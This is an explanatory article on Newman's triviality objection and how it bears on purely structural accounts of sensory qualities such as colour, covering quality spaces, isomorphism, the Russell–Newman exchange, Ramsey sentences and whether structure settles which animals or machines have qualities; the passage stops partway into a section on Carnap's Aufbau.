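# Triviality objections to purely structural accounts of sensory qualities

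## Sensory qualities as positions in a similarity structure

A sensory quality is the qualitative property of a perceptual or bodily state, such as the red of seeing a tomato or the sting of a cut finger. Some philosophers and scientists give a purely structural account of these qualities, on which the red of a visual experience is nothing more than its place in a structure of similarities and differences. In this structure, red is close to orange, further from yellow, and furthest from green. Critics who raise triviality objections reply that any large enough collection of states can meet this condition, so meeting it means very little. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of mind but also draws on logic and on psychophysics, the experimental study of how perceivers respond to measured stimuli. It bears on which animals and machines have sensory qualities.

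### Describing a quality by its neighbours

Austen Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, distinguishes the red that we attribute to an apple from the property of the perceiver's internal state that makes the apple look red. He takes the distinction from Wilfrid Sellars and writes the property of the internal state with an asterisk, red\*. Sensory qualities are properties of this second kind. An internal state can have red\* without being red. Red\* resembles orange\* and differs from green\* in the same pattern in which the colours of things resemble and differ from one another.

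It is hard to say anything informative about a single sensory quality. Asked what the red of an experience is like, most people can only point to something red. Ned Block thought the best answer to what such qualities are was Louis Armstrong's remark about jazz, that anyone who has to ask will never know. Thomas Nagel claimed that any objective description would miss their subjective nature. David Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, traces the difficulty to Block and Nagel's unnecessary assumption that the qualities must be described one at a time. Comparisons between qualities are easy to give and often informative. For example, a person who has never seen orange can still learn that it lies between red and yellow.

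Clark uses this as the model for a definition. Orange is a reddish yellow, as similar to red as to yellow, closer to either than to turquoise, and so on. "Red", "yellow" and "turquoise" are defined in the same way, so the definitions only work together, as one description of the whole system of colours.

Clark argues that orange cannot be defined as the look of ripe oranges, or of light at some wavelength, because different stimuli can produce the same quality and the same stimulus can produce different qualities. Physically different mixtures of light can look exactly alike, and the same light can change in appearance, looking greenish to someone whose eyes have just adapted to red. People also differ in which stimuli look pure green to them. Asked to find the green that is neither yellowish nor bluish in an array of greenish chips, each person with normal colour vision reliably picks the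 same chip every time, but different people pick different chips, so no single stimulus looks pure green to everyone. People do share the pattern of relations among the qualities, and Clark concludes that a definition of a quality may mention only its place in that pattern.

### Structure, isomorphism and symmetry

A quality space is a set of sensory qualities ordered by similarity, with more similar qualities closer together. Researchers can build one by asking people which samples are more alike and computing positions whose distances fit the answers. They can also find the smallest differences between stimuli that a person can detect and chain these steps together. For coloured patches under laboratory conditions, the resulting space has three dimensions (hue, saturation and lightness), but it depends on the samples used. For example, a space built from isolated patches of light doesn't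 include brown, because brown needs a bright surround.

A much smaller space, with six hues in a circle, is enough to define the terms. The hues are red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple, with purple next to red. The only relation, "is a neighbour of", holds between each hue and the two beside it, which makes six neighbouring pairs. If we ignore that the elements are hues and that the relation concerns similarity, we are left with a structure: a set of elements with one or more relations on it, described without saying what the elements or the relations are. This structure has six elements and one relation that links them in a single closed ring.

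Many other things have this structure. Six people who stand in a ring and hold hands have it, with "is holding hands with" in place of "is a neighbour of". If we match the people one to one with the hues, going round both rings in order, two people hold hands exactly when their hues are neighbours. A one-to-one matching of two sets is called an isomorphism when, as here, the relations on one set hold exactly where the relations on the other do.

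The match must be exact, which rules out people standing in a row. If they are matched with the hues in order, any two who hold hands correspond to neighbouring hues. But purple and red are also neighbours, and they correspond to the people at the two ends of the row, who are not holding hands. No other matching does better. Two separate rings of three people also fail, even though each person has two neighbours, as each hue does.

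An isomorphism can also match a structure with itself. Mathematicians call this an automorphism. It is a symmetry, a way of rearranging the elements that preserves every relation between them. Turning the circle of hues by one place moves red to where orange was, orange to where yellow was, and so on, and all neighbours are still neighbours. Flipping the circle about the line from red to green also preserves the relation. Red and green stay put, while orange changes places with purple and yellow with blue. Red can go to any of six positions, orange can then go on either side of it, and those two choices fix where everything else goes. That gives 6 × 2 = 12 automorphisms, made up of six flips and six turns, counting the turn that moves nothing.

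These symmetries matter for any attempt to define red by its position. Anything true of red that can be stated using only the neighbour relation is also true of green and the other four hues. Johannes Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, argues that a structure individuates all its elements, in the sense of settling which one each of them is, only if it has no automorphism except the identity, which leaves every element in place. The six-hue circle has eleven others, so it does not meet this condition. Neither do most of the spaces that mathematicians and physicists work with, including ordinary flat space.

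Some structures give every element a unique position. Holger Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, compares two worlds of three objects each. In the first, all the distances between the objects are equal, so the structure doesn't distinguish one object from another. In the second, the distances are 3, 4 and 5 metres, so each object has a position that no other shares. A structural account of colour needs the real colour space to be more like the second world, and it may well be. Kleiner notes that CIELAB, a standard colour space and the nearest thing we have to a map of experienced colour, is very uneven. Rosenthal argues that if a quality space did have an axis of symmetry, qualities on opposite sides of it would have the same relations and so would be the same qualities. On the six-hue circle, reflection across one axis would merge orange with purple, and once rotations are included,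 only one hue would be left. That seems a good reason to treat the circle as a teaching device and to demand much more of a real quality space.

### Three kinds of structuralism

People who call themselves structuralists about experience may be making any of three claims. The methodological claim is that science should study the structure of experience. The epistemic claim is that structure is all that anyone can know about experience. The ontic claim is that structure is all there is to experience, and that a quality has no intrinsic nature, that is, no nature apart from its relations to other things. A purely structural account of sensory qualities is an ontic claim.

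Writers use these labels differently. Lee and Fink, in *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, call someone a methodological structuralist who thinks that scientific methods give us knowledge only of structure, which is the epistemic claim. The distinction matters because the methodological claim commits a researcher to so little. A psychophysicist who is convinced that every shade of red has an inner nature that cannot be measured can still map colour space without contradiction. Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, defends the method on its own for roughly this reason, since sceptics about the philosophy might otherwise reject the research too.

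*A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness* (Fink, Kob and Lyre 2021) also argues mainly about method, though its authors say they are sympathetic to the ontic claim. They want to distinguish brain activity that underlies an experience from activity that merely accompanies it. They propose that activity underlies a family of experiences only if it preserves the similarities among them, so nobody can find the neural basis of one shade of red without first finding that of the whole colour space. They also accept that, if each colour quality depends on its relations to all the others, people with red–green colour blindness differ from other people in all their colour experiences, not just in how they distinguish red from green.

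In his own later paper, Lyre accepts the full ontic claim in a physicalist and reductionist version, on which experience is relational and its structure mirrors a structure in the brain. But rather than rely on structure alone, he wants the nature of some of the relations specified, and names relations in space and time, to answer an objection that the mathematician Max Newman published in 1928.

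Clark also makes the ontic claim, though he admits that the orange of an experience does not seem to consist in relations to red and yellow. The weight of a bag of groceries likewise seems to belong to the bag alone, but it is a matter of masses and distances, so the bag gets slightly lighter at high tide. Clark offers his account in the same spirit, as an empirical hypothesis about what qualities are and not as an analysis of what we mean by "orange". The analogy shows that a relational property can seem intrinsic, but it does not settle whether sensory qualities are relational. For Clark, the relevant relations are similarities, and he denies that any set of causes and effects is peculiar to sensations of orange.

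Rosenthal agrees that qualities are relational, but he fixes each by its nearest neighbours instead of by the whole space. He also relies on which stimuli a perceiver can tell apart, whereas Clark and Lyre rely on judgments of similarity. Clark had ruled out stimuli, but his case was strongest against definitions meant to hold for everybody. Rosenthal can accept that much, because he tests one individual at a time. Still, because his account relies on stimuli, it is not strictly a purely structural one.

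### Having a quality and being conscious of it

Rosenthal also disagrees with most philosophers about consciousness. *Qualities and Consciousness* describes the more common view as holding that consciousness is built into every sensory quality, so that an unconscious sensation of red is a contradiction in terms. Rosenthal thinks sensory qualities can occur without consciousness. People who firmly deny having seen anything can sometimes guess what was in front of them far more often than chance would predict. He explains this by saying that they were in a state with the relevant quality but were not aware of being in it. An opponent can attribute the correct guesses to brain processing that is not mental. Rosenthal replies that the same processing could then explain conscious discrimination equally well, and qualities would play no part in perception, which he finds hard to believe.

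On Rosenthal's higher-order theory, a state is conscious because the creature is aware of itself as being in that state. Berger and Brown, in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, accordingly count two independent theories in his work, one about which quality a state has and one about whether the state is conscious. Byrne, in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, denies that there are any mental qualities of the sort Rosenthal has in mind. Lyre's structuralism is likewise about which quality an experience has, and he leaves it to other theories to say what makes a state conscious.

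A fruit-sorting machine could have a camera and six internal states, one for each hue in the circle, that are related to one another as the hues are. If position in such a structure were enough for having a sensory quality, the machine would have sensory qualities. On Rosenthal's view of consciousness, it could have them without being conscious, because nothing in the set-up makes it aware of its own states. For anyone who holds that sensory qualities are necessarily conscious, the same six states would make the machine conscious. A condition that is too easy to meet is therefore a much bigger problem for that view than for Rosenthal's.

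For machines, it is also harder to say which qualities a structural description refers to. A researcher who talks to another person about "the structure of colour experience" can rely on shared words and examples to show which qualities and similarities are meant. Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, points out that this fails for non-human systems. Animals have no suitable language, and language models do not use language as we do, so a theory that covers them can only specify the structure abstractly, as some elements with some relation among them. This raises the question of whether such a description can settle which states have which qualities.

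## Newman's objection to Russell

### Knowing the world only by its structure

The objection began as a criticism of a theory about physics. In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell (1927) asked how perception can provide evidence for physics when the world physicists describe is so unlike the world we perceive. All the evidence comes from what he called percepts, experiences such as seeing a patch of red or hearing a note. But physics is about things like light waves and electrons, which nobody perceives.

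Russell's answer starts from the fact that when several people look at a table from different sides, their percepts differ in a regular way, roughly according to the laws of perspective. We can arrange these percepts around a centre, where we take the table to be. Russell assumed that further events surround the same centre in places from which nobody is looking, and that causal laws connect these events with the percepts. He could not prove this, but he thought it made the laws of nature simpler and more continuous, which is how we justify other scientific theories.

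Russell relied on the principle that different percepts have different causes to work out how much we can know about unperceived events. If a person hears two notes at once, two physically different stimuli have reached the ear. We can put the notes in order of pitch, so we can infer that their stimuli also have an order, in some respect that corresponds to pitch. We can't infer what the stimuli are like in themselves. We also can't infer that identical percepts have identical causes, since a man half a mile away looks the same whether or not he is frowning.

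Russell concluded that when we reason from percepts to their causes, "it is only structure that we can validly infer". He made an exception for percepts, whose qualities we know directly, but thought even those qualities make no difference to physics. If one person saw red wherever another saw green, and vice versa, nobody would ever find out and no harm would come of it. But we could discover the difference if one person saw two colours where the other saw only one.

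Russell used "same structure" to mean isomorphism. An accurate map has the same structure as the region it maps, and a gramophone record has the same structure as the music. Relations with the same structure share all their logical properties, which are the properties we can state without saying which relation we have in mind. For example, "before" is transitive, meaning that if one event is before a second and the second is before a third, the first is before the third. Any relation with the same structure is also transitive. A physicist can therefore work out the mathematics of the unperceived world without knowing what relation orders the events in it.

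### The argument

Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, knew the book well. Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, records that he attended the lectures on which Russell based parts of it and helped with two of the chapters. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, called the division between structure and quality very attractive. The division gives us the kind of knowledge of the physical world that one could give a blind man of a picture, and so avoids the awkward idea that the causes of our percepts are wholly unknowable. But he thought it could not be maintained in its strict form. His argument runs as follows, where W is whatever structure physicists attribute to the world.

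1. If we know only the structure of the unperceived world, then all we can say about it is that there is some relation under which it has the structure W.
2. For any collection with the right number of members, there is some relation under which it has the structure W.
3. Therefore, all we can say about the unperceived world is that it has the right number of members.

This would leave physics with nothing to discover except how many things there are. Newman thought that we plainly ask more than that, for example whether matter consists of atoms, which he took to be a question about structure. The London Underground is "atomic" in his sense because the best way to describe it is to give a plan of each station and then a map on which each station is a single dot. Physicists use evidence to settle whether matter also divides into units like this. But if any relation will do, a large enough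 collection is atomic under one relation and not under another, and there is nothing to investigate. In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Demopoulos and Friedman take the heart of the criticism to be that we find out whether the world has such a structure, and that a theory of scientific knowledge has to allow for this.

Russell called the relation that gives the world its structure "causal continuity". Newman replied that the name is no help if it only means "whichever relation gives the world the structure W". If instead we know something about what causal continuity is, then we know more about the unperceived world than its structure, and Russell's claim is false.

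### Why a suitable relation always exists

The argument's second premise is a theorem with a short proof. Let the structure W consist of a set D and a relation R on D, and let C be any collection with as many members as D.

1. Pair the members of D with the members of C, one to one. This is possible because there are equally many of each.
2. Define a relation S on C by declaring that two members of C stand in S exactly when their partners in D stand in R.
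3. The pairing is then an isomorphism, so C has the structure W under S.

The proof depends only on how many members C has. If W has several relations, or relations among three or more things, we copy each across in the same way. Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* gives a slightly more general version, in which C may also be larger than D. In that case, some part of C has the structure W.

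Any six objects can be given the structure of the circle of six hues. Suppose we pair a coin, a key, a spoon, a candle, a stamp and a pebble, in that order, with red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple. Red and orange are neighbours, so we declare the coin and the key to be neighbours, and we continue round the circle until we reach the pebble and the coin. The six objects now have exactly the structure of the hue circle, although we have not moved them or learned anything about them.

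We could have paired them differently. There are 6! = 720 ways to pair six objects with six hues. Turning or flipping the circle of hues before we copy it leaves the same objects as neighbours, so each relation comes from 12 of the pairings, one for each automorphism of the circle. That gives 720/12 = 60 distinct relations, and the coin and the key are neighbours under 24 of them. So we can't work out whether the coin is next to the key just from knowing that the six objects have the structure of the hue circle.

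It doesn't rule out other structures either. There are 10 ways to sort the same objects into two separate rings of three, so the objects have both structures at once, under different relations.

The proof relies on the standard view in logic, which Russell shared, that a relation is in effect the set of pairs it holds between. On this view, "is holding hands with" is the set of pairs of people who are holding hands, and any other set of pairs is just as much a relation, whether or not the pairs have anything in common. This is why the proof can "declare" things to be related, which may seem like cheating. Six objects make 15 pairs, and a two-way relation like holding hands can include or leave out each one, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 such relations on them, including some that form a ring.

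### Real and fictitious relations

The obvious reply to the theorem is that some of these relations are not genuine. Newman considered this reply and made it precise. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. Our relation on the coin, the key and the rest is fictitious, because all we can say about it is which pairs are on the list. Other relations are real. Russell could then claim that the world has the structure W under a real relation, which the theorem does not guarantee.

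Newman answered that real relations in this sense are also too easy to find. Suppose we know one structure that the world has under a real relation. We can draw it as a map, give every event the name of its point on the map, and use the names to build new relations. In his example, four events are named a, α, β and γ, and we want a structure in which a is linked to each of the others and there are no other links. A relation defined only by listing the three pairs would be fictitious, but "has a name from a different alphabet" holds between exactly the same pairs and is more than a list. The same method works on our six objects if we number them from 1 to 6 and count two as neighbours when their numbers are consecutive or are 6 and 1. Demopoulos and Friedman point out that the method works for any list of pairs, because we can find a real relation with the same pattern on some other collection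 and carry it across by matching the members of the two collections.

Relations like these are real only on a very generous definition, and Newman admitted that they are trivial. But he argued that Russell would now have to say that the world has the structure W under an important relation, and explain what makes a relation important. Russell had used the word in discussing geometry, whose theorems are true of sets of numbers as well as of physical space, and had called the physical interpretation the important one. In that case we are choosing between two collections, and we can choose the one connected with our percepts. In Newman's problem the collection is fixed, and we have to choose between relations on it, knowing only which events each one links. Newman saw no basis for the choice unless importance were itself a basic, unanalysable quality of the world, which he thought was absurd.

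This is the least developed step in Newman's paper, and Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis later defended a view close to the one he dismissed, restricting attention to natural relations. Still, the restriction would have been awkward for Russell, because anyone who knows that a relation is important knows more about it than its structure. Newman added that finding a suitable class of relations would not be enough, because we would also need evidence that relations in this class do not produce every possible structure among the events. He thought that when we know what the members of a collection are like, experience leads us to expect that such relations do produce every possible structure among them.

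### Russell's reply

Newman saw only one way to maintain that we know more about unperceived events than that they exist. We would have to know directly what it is for two of them to be next to each other in space and time, or to overlap. We could then infer the structure that events have under this relation, which he called causal proximity. He warned that this would make Russell's theory less appealing. We get our idea of proximity from percepts, so it is not obvious what it means when we apply it to events that nobody perceives. And if we can know one nonstructural fact about the unperceived world, it is hard to say why we could not know others.

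Russell replied to Newman on 24 April 1928, in a letter that Grattan-Guinness prints in full. He accepted that his statements that we know nothing about the physical world except its structure were "either false or trivial", and was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed this himself, but said he had never really meant them. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events belong to one continuous space and time, and in particular that they could be co-punctual, meaning that they all share a region. Percepts can be co-punctual with one another, and Russell thought that we can perceive this relation. A claim about the structure that events have under co-punctuality is therefore about a definite relation, and the theorem does not make it trivial. Russell had not had time to work out how far this answered Newman's objection. Lyre has since revived the idea for the brain's knowledge of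 the outside world.

In his answer of 29 May, Newman still doubted that we understand causal proximity between unperceived events well enough. He thought that our notion of separation in space comes from qualities of our percepts and that we cannot apply it directly to anything else. He was more hopeful about time, because he felt he grasped what it means for unperceived things to happen one after another. Russell never published a reply. But in *Human Knowledge* (1948), he wrote that the relation that orders space-time must come from experience, because otherwise we say little about the world when we say that space-time has a certain geometry. This is the same point Newman made, though Russell did not mention him.

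In *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, Landini (2018) thinks that Russell conceded much less than this suggests. Russell remarked in the letter that a claim about the number of things in the world is not quite trivial if the number is finite, but Landini believes he meant "not finite". On this reading, Russell was thinking of well-orderings, orderings in which every non-empty group of members has a first one. The number of members fixes the structure of a well-ordering only when that number is finite, so Russell could escape Newman's objection by supposing that there are infinitely many events.

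The typed letter contains no "not", however, and Russell corrected its spelling by hand. The remark also makes sense as it stands, since finding that the world contains only finitely many events would be a real discovery. The escape would fail anyway, because the theorem also holds for infinite collections. Landini also argues that Russell needed to add only a known correlation between percepts and their causes, which does not reveal what the causes are like. That may be true, but knowing this correlation still means knowing that a particular relation, causation, holds between them.

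### The modern version

*Is Structure Not Enough* notes that Newman's paper went almost unnoticed until 1985, when William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman drew attention to it again. They restated its argument using a device Frank Ramsey had introduced in 1929, now called the Ramsey sentence. To form the Ramsey sentence of a scientific theory, we divide the theory's vocabulary into observational terms, for things we can observe, and theoretical terms, for things we can't. We then replace each theoretical term with a variable and put "there exist" in front. The result keeps the theory's pattern but no longer specifies which unobservable properties and relations have it.

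Suppose, for example, that a theory consists of the single claim that a metal bar attracts iron exactly when it contains aligned atoms. If we treat "contains" and "aligned atom" as theoretical, its Ramsey sentence is that there are a property X and a relation Y such that a bar attracts iron exactly when it stands in Y to something unobservable that has X. This is true as long as there is at least one unobservable thing, because we can let X be the property of being that thing and let Y link it to all and only the bars that attract iron. If magnets contained no aligned atoms, the original theory would be false, but the Ramsey sentence would still be true. If the theory also included the claim that bars which attract iron point north when hung from a thread, that claim could still be false, because all its terms are observational.

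Demopoulos and Friedman concluded that if a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observable things is true, then its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided that there are the right number of things. Ketland found that this is very nearly correct, and proved an exact version. A theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model (a set of objects and relations of which it is true) that matches the observable facts and has the right number of unobservable objects. This is a problem for structural realists, who want to believe more than that a theory fits the observations, but less than that it is true. If they use Ramsey sentences to state their beliefs, they add to the observations only a claim about how many unobservable objects there are.

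A Ramsey sentence still has its observational terms, which give it most of its content. If we replaced those terms with variables too, the sentence would describe pure structure, and we could learn from it only how many things there are.

### Claims that name the relation

The argument does not make every structural claim trivial. Newman said that statements about the structure of a collection are important when they concern "a given, definite, relation". Suppose that six people are holding hands in two separate rings of three. It is trivially true that they form a single ring under some relation, but we can see by looking that they do not form one under the relation of holding hands. Kleiner attributes the problem to the usual understanding of structural claims, which requires the elements of the structure to be actual features of the world but requires the relation only to exist as a set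 of pairs.

Naming a relation helps only if something besides the structure settles which relation the name stands for. Nothing did this for "causal continuity", so the name did not help Russell. He did not have this problem with percepts. In *The Analysis of Matter*, he lists relations that we can discover just by examining what we perceive, for example, that blue resembles green more than it resembles yellow.

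## How the objection applies to sensory qualities

Newman's objection applies to two kinds of claim about sensory qualities. People make claims about the structure of experience, for example that human colour qualities form a three-dimensional space of a certain shape. They also use structure to decide which systems have sensory qualities, on the principle that a system has colour qualities if its states are related as colours are. Both kinds of claim are nearly empty if any relation counts.

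### Describing the structure of colour experience

Suppose a researcher concludes that the structure of colour experience is E, where E is a set of elements with a relation on it. Kleiner argues that consciousness researchers normally count a claim like this as true if it meets two conditions:

- C1: The elements of E are qualities of experience.
- C2: The relation that E specifies exists.

C1 rules out some structures, such as those whose elements are wavelengths of light, but C2 rules out almost none, because any set of pairs counts as a relation.

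For example, we can arrange the six hues in the wrong order: red, green, orange, blue, yellow, purple and back to red. This ring puts red beside green and orange beside blue, so anyone with normal colour vision would reject it. But its elements are colour qualities and its six pairs exist, so it meets C1 and C2 just as well as the usual circle does. All 60 possible rings of the six hues meet both conditions.

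This problem is in one respect worse than Russell's. His physicist did not know what unperceived events were like, so one might have blamed the problem on that ignorance. Here we know all six elements and can name them, but we still haven't said anything about how they are related.

In *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) find three faults in nearly the same pair of conditions. One is that they give experience incompatible structures. Their example comes from topology, which describes how the parts of a space are connected without measuring distances. A topology on a set is a choice of subsets, called open, that obeys certain rules. In a discrete topology every subset is open, so each element is isolated from the rest. The set of six hues has 64 subsets, and we can declare all of them open. We can also declare only four of them open: the empty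 set, the whole set, the warm hues (red, orange and yellow) and the cool hues (green, blue and purple). Both choices obey the rules, so colour experience would have both a discrete and a non-discrete structure on the same hues.

Another fault is that we can redefine a structure at will. Suppose that red and yellow are each 1 unit from orange and 2 units from each other. Give red and yellow a weight of 10 and orange a weight of 1, and multiply each distance by the sum of the two weights. Red and yellow are now each 11 units from orange but 40 units from each other, so the route from red to yellow through orange is shorter than the direct one, which breaks one of the usual rules for distances. But the conditions don't specify which rules the structure of experience has to obey, so we can drop this rule and keep the new distances.

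Kleiner and Ludwig's last complaint is that the conditions do not depend on facts about experience. They derived the two topologies without using any fact about colour or any other quality, and they reasonably take this as a warning sign. They still think that a structure that meets the conditions can be a useful tool for describing experience, as long as nobody treats it as something found in experience.

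Most experiments on colour escape the problem because they concern a specific relation, judged similarity, and people's judgments could have come out differently. When Kleiner explains colour spaces, he likewise takes the distances to be degrees of similarity that people experience. But C2 is too weak because it does not require a relation to correspond to a feature of experience, and Kleiner proposes adding that requirement.

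### From having the structure to having the qualities

The second form of the objection concerns which systems have sensory qualities. It starts from the purely structural account and ends in a contradiction:

1. A system has colour qualities if it has states with the structure of the colour space.
2. States have that structure if there is some relation, of any kind, under which they are isomorphic to the colour space.
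3. For any collection of states with as many members as the colour space, there is such a relation.
4. Therefore, any system with enough distinguishable states has colour qualities.
5. But some systems with enough distinguishable states have no colour qualities.

Premise 1 applies the purely structural account to a system. Premise 2 depends on reading "purely" literally. If a structural description leaves out what the relation is, any relation with the right pattern fits it. Premise 3 is Newman's theorem.

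The argument applies even to a computer disk left unplugged on a shelf. We can choose any six of its memory cells, each storing a 0 or a 1, and number them from 1 to 6. The elements of our structure are the present states of these cells. We then declare the following pairs to be neighbours: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, 5 and 6, 6 and 1. The six states now have the structure of the hue circle. If the hue circle were the whole of colour space, premises 1 and 2 would give the disk colour qualities, whatever the cells store and even though nothing is reading them. Using the real colour space would only require a longer list of pairs, because a disk has trillions of cells, far more than the number of colours anyone can tell apart.

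One could reject premise 5 and accept that disks have colour qualities. This is easier for someone who thinks, like Rosenthal, that sensory qualities can occur without consciousness. But granting the disk one set of qualities is not enough. On our list, cells 1 and 4 are opposite each other, so their states differ as much as red and green do. If we went round the cells in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6 instead, the same two states would be neighbours, as alike as red and orange. Nothing about the disk makes one order the right one. Anyone who rejects premise 5 therefore has to say either that the two states are both very similar and very different in colour, or that they have a different pair of qualities for each order.

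Since premise 3 is a theorem, most replies reject premise 1 or premise 2. Philosophers who believe in intrinsic qualities reject premise 1. They think red has a nature of its own, so a state could occupy red's position in the structure without being an instance of red.

The other remedies reject premise 2 by limiting which relations count. Some philosophers require that the subject experience the relation, and others require that it be natural. Rosenthal ties it to the stimuli that a perceiver can tell apart. Another option is to count only relations that the rest of the system uses. Fleming and Shea (2024) ask the related question of how various theories of consciousness could "functionally support a quality space". Requiring use can also be a way to reject premise 1, if we treat use as a further condition beyond having the structure. Either way, the account now relies on something besides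 structure, so it is no longer purely structural.

Neuroscientists who look for colour space in the brain already reject premise 2 in practice. In the work that Kob describes, they count two brain states as close when their patterns of activity are similar. Under this relation, the patterns for eight colours form a circle in the visual area V4. In V1, an earlier visual area that also processes colour, their arrangement does not match how we experience the hues. If any relation counted, V1 would have the colour circle too, and comparing the two areas would be pointless.

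### Cheap dimensions

The same fault can arise when we describe qualities by coordinates instead of pairs. Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, models a colour quality as three numbers between −1 and 1, which give its position on red–green, yellow–blue and brightness axes. A structuralist cannot really name the axes like this, because redness is not a structural notion. Chalmers thinks the most consistent structuralist would say only that they are phenomenal dimensions, without saying which ones.

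He warns in a footnote that such dimensions may be "too cheap". Suppose any function that assigns each experience a number between −1 and 1 counts as a phenomenal dimension. Then any set of experiences fits the model, as long as it has no more members than there are real numbers. For example, one function might assign 1 to the smell of coffee and −0.3 to a toothache, a second might assign them 0 and 0.8, and a third 1 and −0.5. These functions place the smell of coffee at (1, 0, 1), which could equally be the position of a bright, pure red, though we have found no respect in which the two are alike.

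Chalmers suggests that phenomenal dimensions may have to correspond to natural or fundamental aspects of experience. His example also shows why insisting that we are talking about experience is not enough. That restricts the elements, as C1 does, but we can still relate them however we like.

### When we cannot point

People can point to examples to show one another which similarities they mean. Kleiner borrows Wittgenstein's remark that being told "that is called sepia" helps someone understand the word only if they already know that it is a word for a colour. Two people who share a language and have normal colour vision know this sort of thing about each other's words.

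We cannot assume the same of a language model, even one that writes sensibly about colour. A model may correctly answer that red is more like orange than like green, but it learned from texts that people wrote, so its answer may only reflect the similarities that people experience. We cannot tell from this answer which relation among the model's own states, if any, is an experienced similarity. Kleiner concludes that Newman's objection applies in full to animals and machines. He thinks this matters for theories of consciousness in general, because a theory should specify what a system experiences without relying on examples that only humans can follow.

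This conclusion may be hasty, because we can fix a relation without pointing to it. For example, we can train a pigeon to peck at one colour and then see which other colours it mistakes for that one. This picks out a definite relation without requiring the pigeon to understand language, though we may still doubt that it is the relation we wanted. Kleiner includes Rosenthal's theory among those that face the problem, but Rosenthal specifies his relation in much this way, so his theory seems less vulnerable than Kleiner suggests.

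Kleiner's main example is integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed. They start from a description of a system's parts and how these affect one another, and compute from it a mathematical object called a Φ-structure, which is supposed to specify what the system is experiencing. Kleiner objects that the computation gives us only the mathematics, without an interpretation in terms of experience. Given C1 and C2, someone who says that an experience has a certain Φ-structure is then saying only how many elements it has.

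This problem concerns describing experience, and integrated information theory does better at attributing experience to systems. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) defines the relations in a Φ-structure as overlaps among the causes and effects that parts of the system specify, so a list of pairs drawn up for an idle disk would not qualify.

They have also begun to supply the missing interpretation. On their account, the experience of visual space consists of "spots", which are regions of the visual field of any size. A spot can include other spots, partly overlap its neighbours, and combine with them into a larger spot. Readers can look for these relations in their own experience, so the claim that visual space has this structure is no longer trivial. The paper gives similar accounts of the flow of time and of seeing objects.

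Colour is harder to analyse than space, because redness does not seem to have any parts. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) accept that their notion of the structure inside a colour quality is only a placeholder. Kleiner's criticism therefore still applies to colour, though no longer to space. Even for space, the interpretation comes from human introspection, so to apply it to a machine we have to assume that the same causal structure would feel the same there.

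### Symmetry and shared structure

Triviality is easy to confuse with the much older problem of the inverted spectrum, which in its usual form is the possibility that two people relate colours to one another in exactly the same way, but one has the quality of red where the other has the quality of green. Chalmers gives a version with coordinates. Pure red is at (1, 0, 1) if we list redness first and blueness second, and pure blue is at (1, 0, 1) if we reverse the order. Someone who knows only that a quality is at (1, 0, 1) on three colour axes cannot tell whether it is pure red or pure blue.

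Chalmers also considers whether another sense might have the same structure as vision. Perhaps there could be an experience of sounds spread over a two-dimensional field, with each sound at the coordinates of some colour. In that case, we could not tell from the structure whether the experience was visual or auditory.

A structure can have any one of these faults without the others. For example, the usual hue circle defines neighbours as the hues that people judge most alike. This structure is not trivial, because people's judgments might have formed a row or two separate rings. But the circle has 12 automorphisms, so a hue's position on it does not distinguish red from green.

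Typical samples of the same hues can also be ordered from lightest to darkest, say yellow, orange, green, red, blue, purple. This order has no symmetry except the identity, because only yellow has five darker hues, only orange has four, and so on. But if we say only that some relation puts the six in order, the claim is again trivial, and it is just as true of our six memory cells. Lyre makes the same point about a bare order sign, ">", on a set of unspecified objects. The sign could mean "older than", "more jealous than" or "possessing 5417 protons more than".

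If we specify that the order is by judged lightness, the claim is neither trivial nor symmetrical. However, six tones ordered by judged loudness have the same structure. Being fourth in the order picks out red among the hues and one tone among the tones, but does not determine whether a quality is a colour or a sound.

The faults therefore need different remedies. Kob notes that colour space has an irregular shape, partly because yellows can be lighter than blues. This irregularity helps to rule out an inverted spectrum and makes it less likely that another sense has the same structure. But it doesn't answer the triviality objection, because we can copy an irregular shape onto the disk as easily as a regular one.

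Structuralists can also deny that symmetry and shared structure are faults. Lyre thinks that his view rules out inverted qualities, and Chalmers expects a consistent structuralist to deny that the structure leaves anything about experience undetermined. On this view, two experiences with exactly the same structure do not differ in any further way. But this reply strengthens the triviality objection, because the cells of the idle disk have the structure of colour space under some relation, and so would have the same qualities as the experience of someone looking at a rainbow.

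## Why adding more relations does not help

The hue circle leaves out much of the structure of colour experience. Colours are similar to different degrees, and two colours can be alike in hue but not in brightness. Red, yellow, green and blue have unique versions, such as the green that is neither yellowish nor bluish, whereas every orange looks both reddish and yellowish. Typical yellows are lighter than typical blues. People also tend to match lighter colours with higher notes, so there are links between the senses too. A structuralist may think the idle disk passed the test only because the hue circle is so simple, and that no disk has the full structure of human colour experience.

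### From one similarity relation to many

Structuralists had reasons besides Newman's objection to want more relations. In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), usually called the *Aufbau* after its German title, Rudolf Carnap tried to construct all the concepts of science from a single relation. His basic elements were elementary experiences, each consisting of everything one person experiences at one moment. Two of them are "part similar" if something in one resembles something in the other, for example if one contains a crimson spot and the other a scarlet spot in nearly the same place.

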